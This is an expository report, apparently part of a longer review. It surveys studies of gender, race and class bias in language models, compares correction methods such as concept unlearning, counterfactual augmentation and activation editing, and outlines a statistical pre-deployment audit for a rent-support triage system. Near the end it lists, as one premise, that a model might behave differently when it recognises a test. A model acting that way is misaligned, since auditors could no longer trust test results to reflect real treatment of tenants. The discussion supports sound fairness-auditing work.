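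### Do a model's associations predict its decisions?

Doubt about whether bias measured inside a model predicts bias in its applications goes back to word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a fixed list of numbers. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) measured how closely these numbers tied women to family and men to careers. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, built them into programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and checked whether the programs' bias rose and fell with that of the embeddings. Across hundreds of trained models they found no reliable link, and in some conditions the two measures moved in opposite directions.

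Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, got a similar result from RoBERTa, an early language model they fine-tuned to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Weakening the model's gender associations before fine-tuning made almost no difference. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the gap. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had already reported that a correction made before fine-tuning could carry over to later tasks.

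Some of the disagreement over whether intrinsic and extrinsic bias are correlated comes from the choice of tests. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between the two disappeared when the researchers measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset from the one used for the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with the same words in both kinds of test. Moderate to high correlations then appeared for pronouns, but there was little or no correlation for hate speech.

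Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found the highest correlations in *Bias after Prompting*, which tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models. The correlation between intrinsic bias and bias after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender and at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status, where 1 is a perfect match. But both measurements used the same sentences and questions, so their agreement is not very surprising. These correlations don't show that a model's associations predict what it will do with a loan file.

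In that experiment, changing "he" to "she" shifted Llama 3 8B's choice of occupation by an average of 49 percentage points when the sentence left unclear which of two workers the pronoun referred to, and by 7 points when the sentence made it clear. Stereotypes seem to affect the model's choice most when the sentence gives it little other information.

Some Chilean surnames mark a family as elite. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether eight recent models associate these surnames with status and whether the surnames affect their decisions. To measure the association, he had each model divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige and types of school for people with various surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more. The models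 then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence under each surname. The average scores for elite and common surnames differed by 0.01 points in Gemini and 0.05 in Claude.

Models with stronger associations did not favour elite surnames more, although eight models are too few to rule out a link. Each profile gave four relevant pieces of evidence. The result might differ for profiles with less evidence, or for signs of class that look relevant to the decision, such as a school or a job. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and try other contexts, but the main experiment exceeded the spending limit he had set in advance.

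A researcher has to change a model and then look at its decisions to find out what removing a stereotype does, because a correlation across models cannot establish the effect of that change.

### Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning

Arzaghi and colleagues call their method Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning. It retrains a model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which the stereotyped answer is "women" and the alternative is "men". Before retraining, Llama 3.1 gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 0.78 and the alternative 0.22, counting only those two answers.

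Training adjusts a model to make a number, called the loss, as small as possible. Here the loss has four terms:

- **Unlearning** lowers the probability of "women".
- **Learning** raises the probability of "men".
- **Gap** is the squared difference between the two probabilities. At 0.78 and 0.22 it is 0.56 squared, or about 0.31, and it falls to zero when the answers are equally likely.
- **Normalisation** penalises the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of its original self on neutral questions, so that it keeps its general abilities.

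The full formula is:

Loss = −λ₁ × (−log P(women)) + λ₂ × (−log P(men)) + λ₃ × (P(women) − P(men))² + λ₄ × drift on neutral questions

The four λ values set the weight of each term, and the researchers chose them separately for each model.

The gap term is what distinguishes this method from ordinary unlearning, which developers use to make a model forget private or dangerous material. The unlearning and learning terms have no natural stopping point. They keep rewarding the model until "women" has a probability of 0 and "men" has a probability of 1, and a model that always blames men is no fairer than one that usually blames women. This is close to what happened when Arzaghi and colleagues left the gap term out:

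| Model | Stereotyped answer, original model | After ordinary unlearning | After adding the gap term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.780 | 0.695 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.807 | 0.000 | 0.454 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 0.709 | 0.008 | 0.486 |

The correction hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. It also reduced gender bias, though much less, on two other sets of questions, which included names and pronouns not used in the training. On one set, the gap between Phi-3's two answers fell only from 0.631 to 0.600.

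Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that all four terms are necessary. Their results for Gemma don't quite support this, because training with the learning term alone left a gap of 0.074, slightly smaller than the full method's 0.092. The gap term seems essential mainly when the unlearning and learning terms push in the same direction.

### What unlearning did to decisions

The researchers then gave the original and corrected models three tasks. One was to predict from census data whether each of 22,835 people in Utah had a job. Another was to predict whether each of 48,842 American adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The third, the only one that resembled a real lending decision, was to sort 1,000 German loan applicants into good and bad credit risks.

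For every task, the researchers used each model as a feature extractor for a simple statistical program and also fine-tuned it to answer yes or no itself. They measured the gap between men and women in selection rates, overall accuracy and error rates.

In 47 of 54 comparisons between an original and a corrected model, the gap was smaller after the correction, and accuracy stayed about the same. But most of the improvements were small. On the two large datasets, the gap in selection rates fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. In the income data, the gap remained around 30 points.

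A smaller gap in selection rates is also not always an improvement. In the employment data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, so a program that made no mistakes would show a gap of 10 points. Error rates are the better guide. The table gives the equalized-odds gap for the fine-tuned models, which adds the difference between men and women among people whose correct answer was yes to the difference among those whose correct answer was no:

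| Model | Employment | Income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The worst exception is Llama on German credit, where the error gap nearly doubled and the gap in selection rates rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Gemma also became less fair on German credit by all three measures when it was used as a feature extractor. Because the dataset has only 1,000 records, some of these changes may be noise, but so may Phi-3's large improvement on the same data.

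For the fine-tuned models, the improvements in selection rates and error rates are statistically significant. The test is based on how many comparisons improved (eight of nine for each measure), not on how much they improved. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, highlighted gains of 48% and 82%, which come from the most favourable cases. The 48% is the fall in one accuracy gap for Gemma on the employment data, from 0.199 to 0.104.

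Removing a stereotype can make decisions fairer, but only slightly. In Llama, the method removed about nine tenths of the measured association but less than a tenth of the error gap on the two large datasets. Most of the gap probably came from the records used for fine-tuning, as Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa. If a lender trains a corrected model on the lender's own unfair decisions, the model will probably relearn much of the unfairness.

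The method has corrected only associations with gender, and only for men and women. A developer could write similar questions about class, but the right answers would be harder to decide. Equal probabilities make sense for "women" and "men" when nothing else is known about the borrower, but less sense for "people on low incomes" and "people on high incomes", because a low income makes a loan harder to repay. It would be better to start with questions about honesty or diligence.

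### Counterfactual data augmentation

In counterfactual data augmentation, the trainer copies every fine-tuning record, changes the person's sex in the copy and keeps the outcome the same. If the original shows a man who repaid, the copy shows a woman with the same finances who repaid. Related details, such as "husband" or "wife", have to change too. Every outcome then appears equally often for both sexes, so the model is less likely to learn to use sex as a predictor.

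Arzaghi and colleagues compared augmentation with unlearning. In the fine-tuned models, augmentation alone produced a statistically significant improvement only in error rates. It worked best when combined with unlearning. When Llama served as a feature extractor for the employment data, the gap in selection rates was 8.4 points in the original model, 8.0 with augmentation, 7.1 with unlearning and 1.4 with both.

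The method doubles the training data, which roughly doubles the training time, and the trainer has to repeat it for each new task. It can also reduce accuracy. On German credit data, the feature extractors' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 70% and 74%. Of the 1,000 applicants in that dataset, 700 are good risks. A program that approved everyone would therefore be right 70% of the time and show no gap between men and women, so a small gap means little when accuracy is that low.

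Augmentation also changes only the details that its designers chose to swap. If a bank was too harsh on part-time workers, and the women in its records worked part time more often than the men, swapping the sex in each record leaves the penalty for part-time work in the copies. Steed and colleagues tried a related correction, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, and it barely changed the fine-tuned model's bias.

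Class is harder to swap than sex because there is no single word to change. A trainer who replaced a poor area's postcode with a wealthy area's would also have to decide whether to change the applicant's school, job history and writing style. If the trainer changed all of them, the copy might no longer describe someone with the same qualifications.

### Training models to refuse or to answer even-handedly

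Developers already train their models to avoid discriminatory answers, partly by rewarding refusals and balanced replies. Most deployers have no other protection unless they add it themselves, and this training works much better for some questions than for others.

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on seven kinds of task, from open choices between two people to filling in blanks. They conclude that training teaches models to avoid bias in obvious tests, while the stereotypes survive in disguised ones. The results for GPT-5.4 mini only partly support this. As the conclusion predicts, the model refused 22.9% of the open choices and only 1.6% of the sentence completions. But when it did answer an open choice, it picked the stereotyped person every time, whereas 57% of its completions were stereotyped, not far from an even split. The training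 had taught the model when to decline, but apparently little about how to choose fairly when it answers. A model in a screening system that requires a score can't decline, so it needs to choose fairly.

The protection is also uneven between groups. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that paired a race with an insulting description, but only 1.3% of those that paired a class with one. Class also had one of the highest overall rates of stereotyped answers, 76% compared with 61% for race. The figure for class may partly overstate bias, because the class prompts covered clothing, food and housing, where upper-class people do have more expensive things. The low refusal rate for class is specific to the fill-in-the-blank task. Across all seven tasks, models refused 12.3% of prompts about class, nearly as high as the rate for gender. Like the *SocioEval* tests, this work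 comes from a company that sells AI testing.

Training can even worsen a model's results on indirect tests of bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training meant to make it safe and helpful. When they asked directly whether "black" was related to things like guilt and weapons, biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. They also examined activations in the smaller 8B models and found that the trained version was more likely to treat "black" and "white" as colours. They suspect that it therefore failed to detect that the question was about race and applied no caution.

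That explanation is plausible, since revolvers are often black. But it limits how far the result applies to hiring, because résumés rarely contain the word "black." When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. The training seems to have worked, or slightly overcorrected, for names, which employers' files usually contain.

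Training a model to prefer unstereotyped answers does not reliably balance it either. Arzaghi and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, a common technique that shows the model two answers and trains it towards the preferred one. They marked the unstereotyped answer as preferred, but Llama's gap fell only from 0.560 to 0.510.

### Anti-bias instructions

An instruction is the easiest correction to make, because anyone who writes the prompt can add one. Instructions gave mixed results in the mortgage experiments, and in hiring, an instruction that works can easily stop working.

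Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The instructions kept racial gaps close to zero in a bare prompt but failed once the prompt described a real employer. For some combinations of model, instruction and employer, the gap reached 15 points. A test on a bare prompt therefore doesn't show whether an instruction will still work after an employer adds text from its careers page.

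Telling a small model not to discriminate can make it more biased. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decide on invented job and university applicants whose names signalled race. They scored bias from 0 to 50, where 0 meant that applicants with the same qualifications got the same decision whatever their race. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3.

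Several other instructions reduced Gemma's score to 0, but only because it then rejected every applicant. Llama's score also fell to almost 0, because it accepted nearly everyone. Both results would look like successes if judged only by the gap between groups, so any test of an instruction has to report the overall acceptance rate too.

Asking the model to reconsider its answer, a technique called self-debiasing, has similar problems. When Arzaghi and colleagues used it on fine-tuned models, it did not significantly improve fairness by any measure, and Phi-3's accuracy on German credit fell from 68% to 52%. Sivakumar and colleagues tried a range of prompts meant to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. An instruction is so easy to add that it is still worth trying, but deployers should rely on it only with the exact prompt and model they have tested.

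### Editing the representation of race and sex

If a model cannot be relied on to ignore race when told to, developers can instead remove information about race while the model is running. Karvonen and Marks did this by editing the activations in each layer.

They began with a set of artificial scenarios in which only the person's race or sex changed. At each layer, they averaged the activations for one group and for the other. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction along which the model distinguishes the groups. They then found the midpoint between the two groups on that line. While the model reads a résumé, the method moves every activation to the midpoint in that direction and leaves everything else alone:

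edited activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the texts about white people average 3 on the line and those about Black people average −1. The midpoint is 1, so every résumé gets the value 1, whoever wrote it. The control vectors in the lending experiment instead pushed activations by a chosen amount, and only for applicants of one race. With the same value for everyone, the employer doesn't have to know any applicant's race, so the method is easier to defend as equal treatment.

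In four open models, this kept racial and gender gaps below 2.5 points in every scenario, including those where instructions had failed, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black university's alumni network, although the researchers had derived the directions from much more obvious signals. The average acceptance rate in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell slightly, by between 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 points in the smaller Gemma 3 model.

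Nguyen and Tan had less success. They searched for the part of the activations that encodes race and replaced it with an average over all races, which cut Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%. But the correction could fail when they changed the prompt's layout or stated race explicitly, so a deployer would have to repeat its tests after any change to the prompt. Their models were roughly a tenth the size of the larger ones in the other experiment, and their technique was also different, so it is unclear which difference explains the weaker result.

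Sun and colleagues reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2% by making Llama 3 8B more aware of race. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the tasks are different. Noticing race may prompt the model to be careful in a word game, while the model does not need to be aware of race to make a hiring decision.

Editing activations requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so a company that uses a closed model over the internet can't do it. None of these experiments tested for a direction that represents class. If one exists, it may well overlap with income, education and job history, and a lender that erased it could also erase part of the financial record it needs.

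### Removing names and other signals

Redaction, which removes details from the input before the model processes it, works well when those details cause the bias. In the Japanese hiring experiment, deleting names removed nearly all of the gap between men and women. Redaction can be done without access to the model, and it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Text without names or pronouns can still reveal a person's gender or ethnicity. Steed and colleagues used biographies with the pronouns removed, but the model still did worse at recognising female surgeons because words such as "mother" remained. In the Singapore résumés, which had no names, languages and hobbies revealed ethnicity. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added only a university alumni network, models still showed a racial gap of several points.

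Wording can itself indicate social class. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested three models on 15 sentences, each written in both standard American English and African American English. Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 in particular inferred little formal education and a working-class background from the African American English versions. Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the larger dialect experiments. Software that deletes names and addresses would not have prevented these inferences.

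A deployer can also replace details with only the information that matters for the decision. For example, "BSc in computer science, accredited university" keeps the qualification and drops the name of the college, and an address can become "within commuting distance". This gets harder as the text gets longer, and removing every hint of class from a caseworker's notes might also remove the reason the person needs help.

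Redaction can also shift scores for reasons unrelated to bias. In the Chilean experiment, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants about 3 to 6 points lower when their surname was shown, whether it was elite, common or rare. An employer that removed names but kept its old cut-off would let more people through. The experiment also suggests that hiding surnames would have done little for fairness in those eight models, since scores barely differed between elite and common surnames.

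### Separate cut-offs

The remaining methods adjust the model's results without changing the model. Arzaghi and colleagues note that changing the cut-off score is common with conventional prediction programs, and it works the same way on a language model's scores.

An employer can narrow a gap in selection rates by lowering the cut-off score for the group that passes less often. For example, a screening system with a cut-off of 70 might advance 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 210 of 1,000 from another. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 68 for the second group only, and 30 more people pass, that group's rate rises to 24% and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The employer does not need to know what caused the gap, so the method works even when the cause is a proxy that nobody has found.

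Using a different cut-off for each group means that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. If the groups are races or sexes, this is disparate treatment in the United States, where Title VII expressly prohibits it for cut-offs, and direct discrimination in Britain. A lender in either country would face much the same risk. The method also requires the deployer to know each applicant's group, and it corrects the group totals without making any individual score more accurate.

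Changing the cut-off for everyone is safer. If 450 people in the first group and 370 in the second score at least 65, a cut-off of 65 gives an impact ratio of 0.37 divided by 0.45, or 0.82, and everyone faces the same rule. The employer would have to hold 820 interviews instead of 510. Lowering a cut-off does not always narrow the gap, so the employer has to try it on its own test files.

Separate cut-offs by social class are often lawful, because few laws protect class. For example, Montgomery County's admissions rule requires higher scores from pupils at affluent schools. The lawsuit against it shows the risk that a court will see a hidden racial purpose in such a rule. An employer would also need reliable evidence of each applicant's class, and a postcode is a crude measure.

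### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Two systems can be equally accurate and still treat groups very differently, because they make mistakes about different people. A deployer can therefore test several systems and choose the fairest of those that do the job well enough. The systems might differ in their models, prompts, sets of documents or cut-offs, or in which of the corrections above they use.

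The employment predictions of Arzaghi and colleagues show what such a search can find, although the researchers did not present them that way. With Gemma as the feature extractor, the original version was 75.7% accurate, with a selection-rate gap of 7.1 points and an error gap of 0.264. Combining unlearning and augmentation raised accuracy to 77.1% and reduced the gaps to 1.4 points and 0.190. A deployer who tested only the original would not have known that a fairer and slightly more accurate version was available. On German credit, the same combination made Gemma less accurate and widened both gaps, so the search has to use the deployer's own task.

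Before testing, the deployer should decide how much accuracy it is willing to give up and which gaps it will measure. It then runs every candidate system on the same test files, discards those that are not accurate enough, and picks the one with the smallest gaps. Finally, it tests that system on new files, because the best of many results tends to be partly due to chance. If 20 systems all had a true gap of 5 points, and chance typically moved each measurement by 2 points, the smallest measured gap would be only about 1.3 points.

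Searching for a less discriminatory alternative carries less legal risk than setting separate cut-offs, because it changes the system for everyone and doesn't adjust any individual's score by group. American employers have a further reason to search, since they can lose a disparate impact claim if they refuse such an alternative. However, the Justice Department's view of changes meant to alter the racial balance makes the search riskier than it used to be. It helps to record how each option affects accuracy, cost and the gap between groups.

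A search for a less biased system can succeed only if the candidates include one. If an employer tries ten prompts on a single model that penalizes informal writing, all ten may produce the same bias. The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. If a welfare office measures it by how well each candidate system reproduces its caseworkers' past decisions, the office will tend to choose the system that best copies the caseworkers' prejudices.

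### Comparing the methods

The last column covers the experiments described above. There are few tests on class, and none shows that a correction made a lending, hiring or benefits decision fairer to poorer people.

| Method | Who can apply it | Needs the model's weights? | Reaches proxies? | Tested on class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning | Developer, or a deployer that runs an open model | Yes | Partly: it reduced bias with unfamiliar names and pronouns | No, gender only |
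| Counterfactual data augmentation | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Yes, or a fine-tuning service | Only those the trainer swaps | No, gender only |
| Training to refuse or answer even-handedly | Mainly the developer | Yes | Unevenly: models often miss indirect cues | Yes, in artificial tasks, with weak results |
| Anti-bias instructions | Anyone who writes the prompt | No | Unreliably | Only in question-answering tests |
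| Editing race and sex in the activations | Anyone who runs an open model | Yes | Yes, for race signalled by a university | No |
| Redaction | Deployer or vendor | No | Only those it finds and removes | Surnames only, where it had little to correct |
| Separate cut-offs by group | Deployer | No | Yes, because it acts on the results | No |
| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Developer, vendor or deployer | No, unless a candidate does | Yes, if the test files contain them | No |

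## What a check before deployment has to cover

A hypothetical city agency receives 6,000 requests for rent support a year. Tenants fill in a form and explain their situation in their own words, and some files also contain years of case notes. The agency wants a language model to summarise each request and mark it as urgent or ordinary. Caseworkers open urgent requests within two days and ordinary ones within six weeks, and they still decide who gets money. The agency buys access to a closed model, so it can change the prompt but can't retrain the model.

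The closest real experiment gives reason for caution because its models ranked the same households differently when run again. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) had two small open models rank households that had sought homelessness services in St. Louis, running each ranking twice on the same files. The correlation between the two runs was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Larger models may be steadier, but the researchers could use only models that ran on their own computers because the files were confidential.

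### State the use and who could be harmed

The agency first has to decide what "urgent" means. American homelessness services prioritise the most vulnerable households, while hospitals often start with the patients who will benefit most from treatment. Pokharel and colleagues also asked eight models which of two households should get longer-term housing, and in one version gave them only predictions of who would become homeless again. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven models favoured the one at lower risk. If the agency asks a model only for "the most urgent cases", the choice of model may decide a policy question that the city should decide itself. Suppose the agency defines a request as urgent if the tenant could lose their home within 30 days.

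The worst error is to put a tenant's urgent request in the ordinary queue, because the tenant could be evicted before anyone reads it. A request wrongly marked urgent only makes others wait a little longer. The tenants most at risk are probably those who explain themselves badly or leave parts of the form empty. Unanswered questions influenced both models' rankings of families and young people in St. Louis. A tenant might skip a question about violence at home because the violent partner is in the room, so the agency should also test how the model handles blank answers.

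### Test the whole system

Testers should submit each file the way a tenant would, with the real form, prompt and settings, and record what appears on the caseworker's screen. Testing the parts separately is not enough. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that two fair components can make an unfair system when one feeds the other. For example, the step that sorts requests might work equally well for everyone when files are complete. But if the summaries it receives leave out the eviction date more often when a tenant writes informally, those tenants will end up in the wrong queue more often.

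If the system ranks requests by comparing two at a time, the agency can run a cheap test of consistency first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, took 30 cases and had models make all 435 possible comparisons. They then counted circular triads, in which the model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. The coefficient of consistency is:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads found / largest number possible)

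With 30 cases, there can be at most 1,120 circular triads, so 112 would give a score of 0.90. A model that chose at random would score about 0.09. The agency also has to repeat the ranking, because the model with the fewest contradictions was never the one whose rankings changed least between runs. Neither test can detect a model that is consistently biased.

### Choose the signals and build the pairs

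The agency then decides which signs of group or class to vary. Here is a starting set of six:

| Signal | What changes between the two versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Poor area or wealthy area | Rent, arrears, type of home |
| Benefit history | A claim that ended four years ago, or none | Present income and benefits |
| Spelling | Errors or none in the tenant's statement | Facts and length |
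| Dialect | Dialect or standard English | Facts and tone |
| Job gap | Two years without work, ending three years ago, or none | Present job and pay |
| Name | The ethnic group it suggests | Everything else |

The gap and the benefit claim have to be in the past because a recent job loss is real evidence of need. The agency would also add characteristics such as sex, age and disability. It would test combinations of characteristics too, since a model might overlook an informal style from a tenant in a wealthy area but not from one in a poor area. As in hiring, testers have to look for differences in both directions.

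The best material for the test is the agency's own past requests, with names and other identifying details removed. A language model can write the altered versions, but *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends writing test files with one family of models and scoring them with another, because models can favour their own writing. People who speak the dialect should check the altered versions, because otherwise the test may measure how the model reacts to a caricature of the dialect.

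Anthis and colleagues object that altering the text, even in a good pair, doesn't produce a realistic counterfactual person, because people from different backgrounds differ in more than their writing style. The agency therefore also needs to compare results across real requests.

### How many pairs

A pair counts as a flip if only one of its two versions is placed in the urgent queue. If, for example, writing in dialect moves 4% of requests out of the urgent queue and 2% into it, then for every 1,000 tenants who write in dialect, 20 more lose a place than gain one.

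McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues used on their mortgage pairs, ignores the pairs that didn't flip and examines whether the rest split evenly. If b pairs flipped one way and c the other, the test calculates (b − c)² / (b + c). A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no bias. The agency also wants 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real bias of this size four times out of five. With p₁ and p₂ as the two flip rates, the number of pairs needed is:

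n = [1.96 × √(p₁ + p₂) + 0.8416 × √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For flip rates of 0.04 in one direction and 0.02 in the other, the required sample is (0.4801 + 0.2055)² / 0.0004, or about 1,175 pairs. The tester would then expect roughly 47 flips one way and 24 the other, which gives a test statistic of 7.5. With only 200 pairs, the expected flips are 8 and 4, which gives a statistic of 1.3, and the test would miss the bias about four times in five.

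More comparisons produce more false alarms. If the agency made 21 comparisons at the 5% level, it would expect one false alarm even from an unbiased system. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each one needs more pairs:

| What the agency tests | Comparisons | Pairs for each | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 1,175 | 1,175 |
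| Six signals | 6 | 1,814 | 10,884 |
| Six signals and every combination of two | 21 | 2,255 | 47,355 |
| Nine signals and every combination of two | 45 | 2,521 | 113,445 |

For the third row, the agency needs only 2,255 different requests, not 47,355, because it can make 21 altered versions of each. That means running the system 49,610 times, including the originals. Agarwal and colleagues used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. That is reasonable when the aim is to find signals to investigate further.

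Smaller biases need far more pairs to detect. A single comparison would need about 3,920 pairs to detect a difference between flip rates of 3% and 2%. Random variation in the model's answers also makes bias harder to detect. If it raised the rates from 4% and 2% to 14% and 12%, the net effect on tenants would be the same, but the test would need about 5,100 pairs. It's therefore worth making the system more stable before testing it for bias.

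### Read the summaries and count the errors

Queue placements can look equal while the summaries differ, as the reasons for refusal differed in the mortgage experiment. The models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated lower pay for women, but they recommended management jobs to men only slightly more often, so a tester who looked only at the job lists would have found little difference. The written recommendations described women with more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency, largely because the models repeated wording from the résumés.

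For rent support, omissions matter most. The agency can list the facts that every summary must contain, such as the eviction date, the arrears, any children and any serious illness, and count how often each one is missing for each group. As with the care notes, tone is harder to judge. Staff should read a sample of paired summaries without knowing which signal changed, and note any difference that could affect a caseworker's opinion.

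The agency should also compare error rates wherever it knows the right answer. For many past requests, it can use the eviction date to tell whether the request was urgent under its 30-day rule. If the system sends 12% of urgent requests from one group to the ordinary queue and 6% from another, people with urgent requests in the first group are twice as likely to suffer the worst error, even if both groups have the same share of requests in the urgent queue.

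Later events sometimes show whether a model's prediction was right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a conventional model for an American county that predicts which tenants facing eviction will need homelessness services within a year. The researchers could check its predictions against county records, and they also ran it in shadow mode, on new cases without affecting anyone. Such records can be misread, because a tenant who received rent support and kept their home may have been an urgent case who would have lost it without the money.

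### Fix what fails, and decide beforehand what stops the launch

If the system fails the dialect comparison, the agency might have it extract the eviction date and arrears into fixed fields and sort requests by those fields alone. The agency then has to rerun every comparison, because correcting for one signal can worsen the bias linked to another, and use new files for the final test.

The agency should write down its pass mark before it sees any results. "No significant difference" is a poor pass mark, because almost any system can pass a small test. Suppose 1,175 pairs produce flip rates of 3.5% and 2.5%. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, so the true gap could be larger than the one that first worried the agency. A better rule is to launch only if the whole interval lies within 2 points of zero. Equal flip rates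 of 3% would pass, because the interval would extend only 1.4 points on either side of zero.

The rule also needs a limit on the total number of decisions that flip, since a system that changes the outcome for 10% of tenants in each direction because of their spelling has no net gap but is still arbitrary. It should also set a limit for missing eviction dates and name the official who can stop the launch. Amsterdam wanted certainty that Smart Check did not discriminate, which no test can provide. If an agency chooses a number in advance, staff have a standard they can meet, and a bad result is harder to excuse once the agency has spent the money.

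### Include the caseworker

The agency may argue that its caseworkers will catch the model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this in hiring. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave each up to four rounds of screening for one of 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the experiment's purpose.

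Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set these recommendations to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias roughly matched what they had measured in three real models, and the severe version recommended candidates of only one race. Because participants chose three of the four qualified people, they had to favour one race. For well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, they favoured the white candidates this often:

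| Recommendations | Rounds in which participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 9% |

Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs.

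The experiment has some weaknesses. Most participants had little hiring experience, and nothing depended on their choices. The researchers also dropped about a third of the rounds, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and the rest because of an error in the recommendations. The remaining 1,526 rounds still show a very large effect. The proposed remedy has less support. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, but in the paper, none of the direct comparisons behind that figure is statistically significant.

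The agency should run part of its check with caseworkers, because they know their field better than online volunteers but are also busy, and the model's output determines which requests they see first. The agency can give them test requests on the real screen, including some with a missing fact or in the wrong queue, and record how often they open the original and correct the mistake. No caseworker should see both versions of a pair. Another group should handle the same requests without the model, so the agency can tell whether the new process is fairer than the one it replaces.

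### Whether passing is enough

Suppose the system passes. The case for relying on that result has four premises:

1. The test files resemble real requests.
2. The vendor does not change the model.
3. The model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.
4. Staff keep to the stated use.

If all four hold, the agency can expect the model to treat real tenants much as it treated the test files. The evidence is stronger for some of the four than for others.

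**Test files.** Synthetic files can miss much of what real files contain. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (Lin, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) used the private records of an American housing agency to create 87 synthetic clients with realistic case notes. Among clients with more than one note, the synthetic histories came close to only 4.3% of the real ones, while an equally large random sample of real clients covered 18.6%. Clients with a single note were easier to imitate (26.3%, compared with 31.7% for the real sample). The synthetic notes also recorded less of how clients responded, which is where a tenant's own way of speaking is likely to appear.

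Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) are more positive about synthetic text in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They measured models' biases about politicians, companies and news sources with both AI-written and real sentences. For Llama 3 70B, the two sets of results had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. But the models were classifying short texts, and the researchers had removed distracting details from the real ones. Together, the two papers suggest that synthetic files are good enough for short forms but poor substitutes for long case histories. Hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks are consistent with this, because gaps that were absent with bare prompts appeared when they added a real company's details. Using real past requests avoids most of this problem, though future tenants may still differ from past ones.

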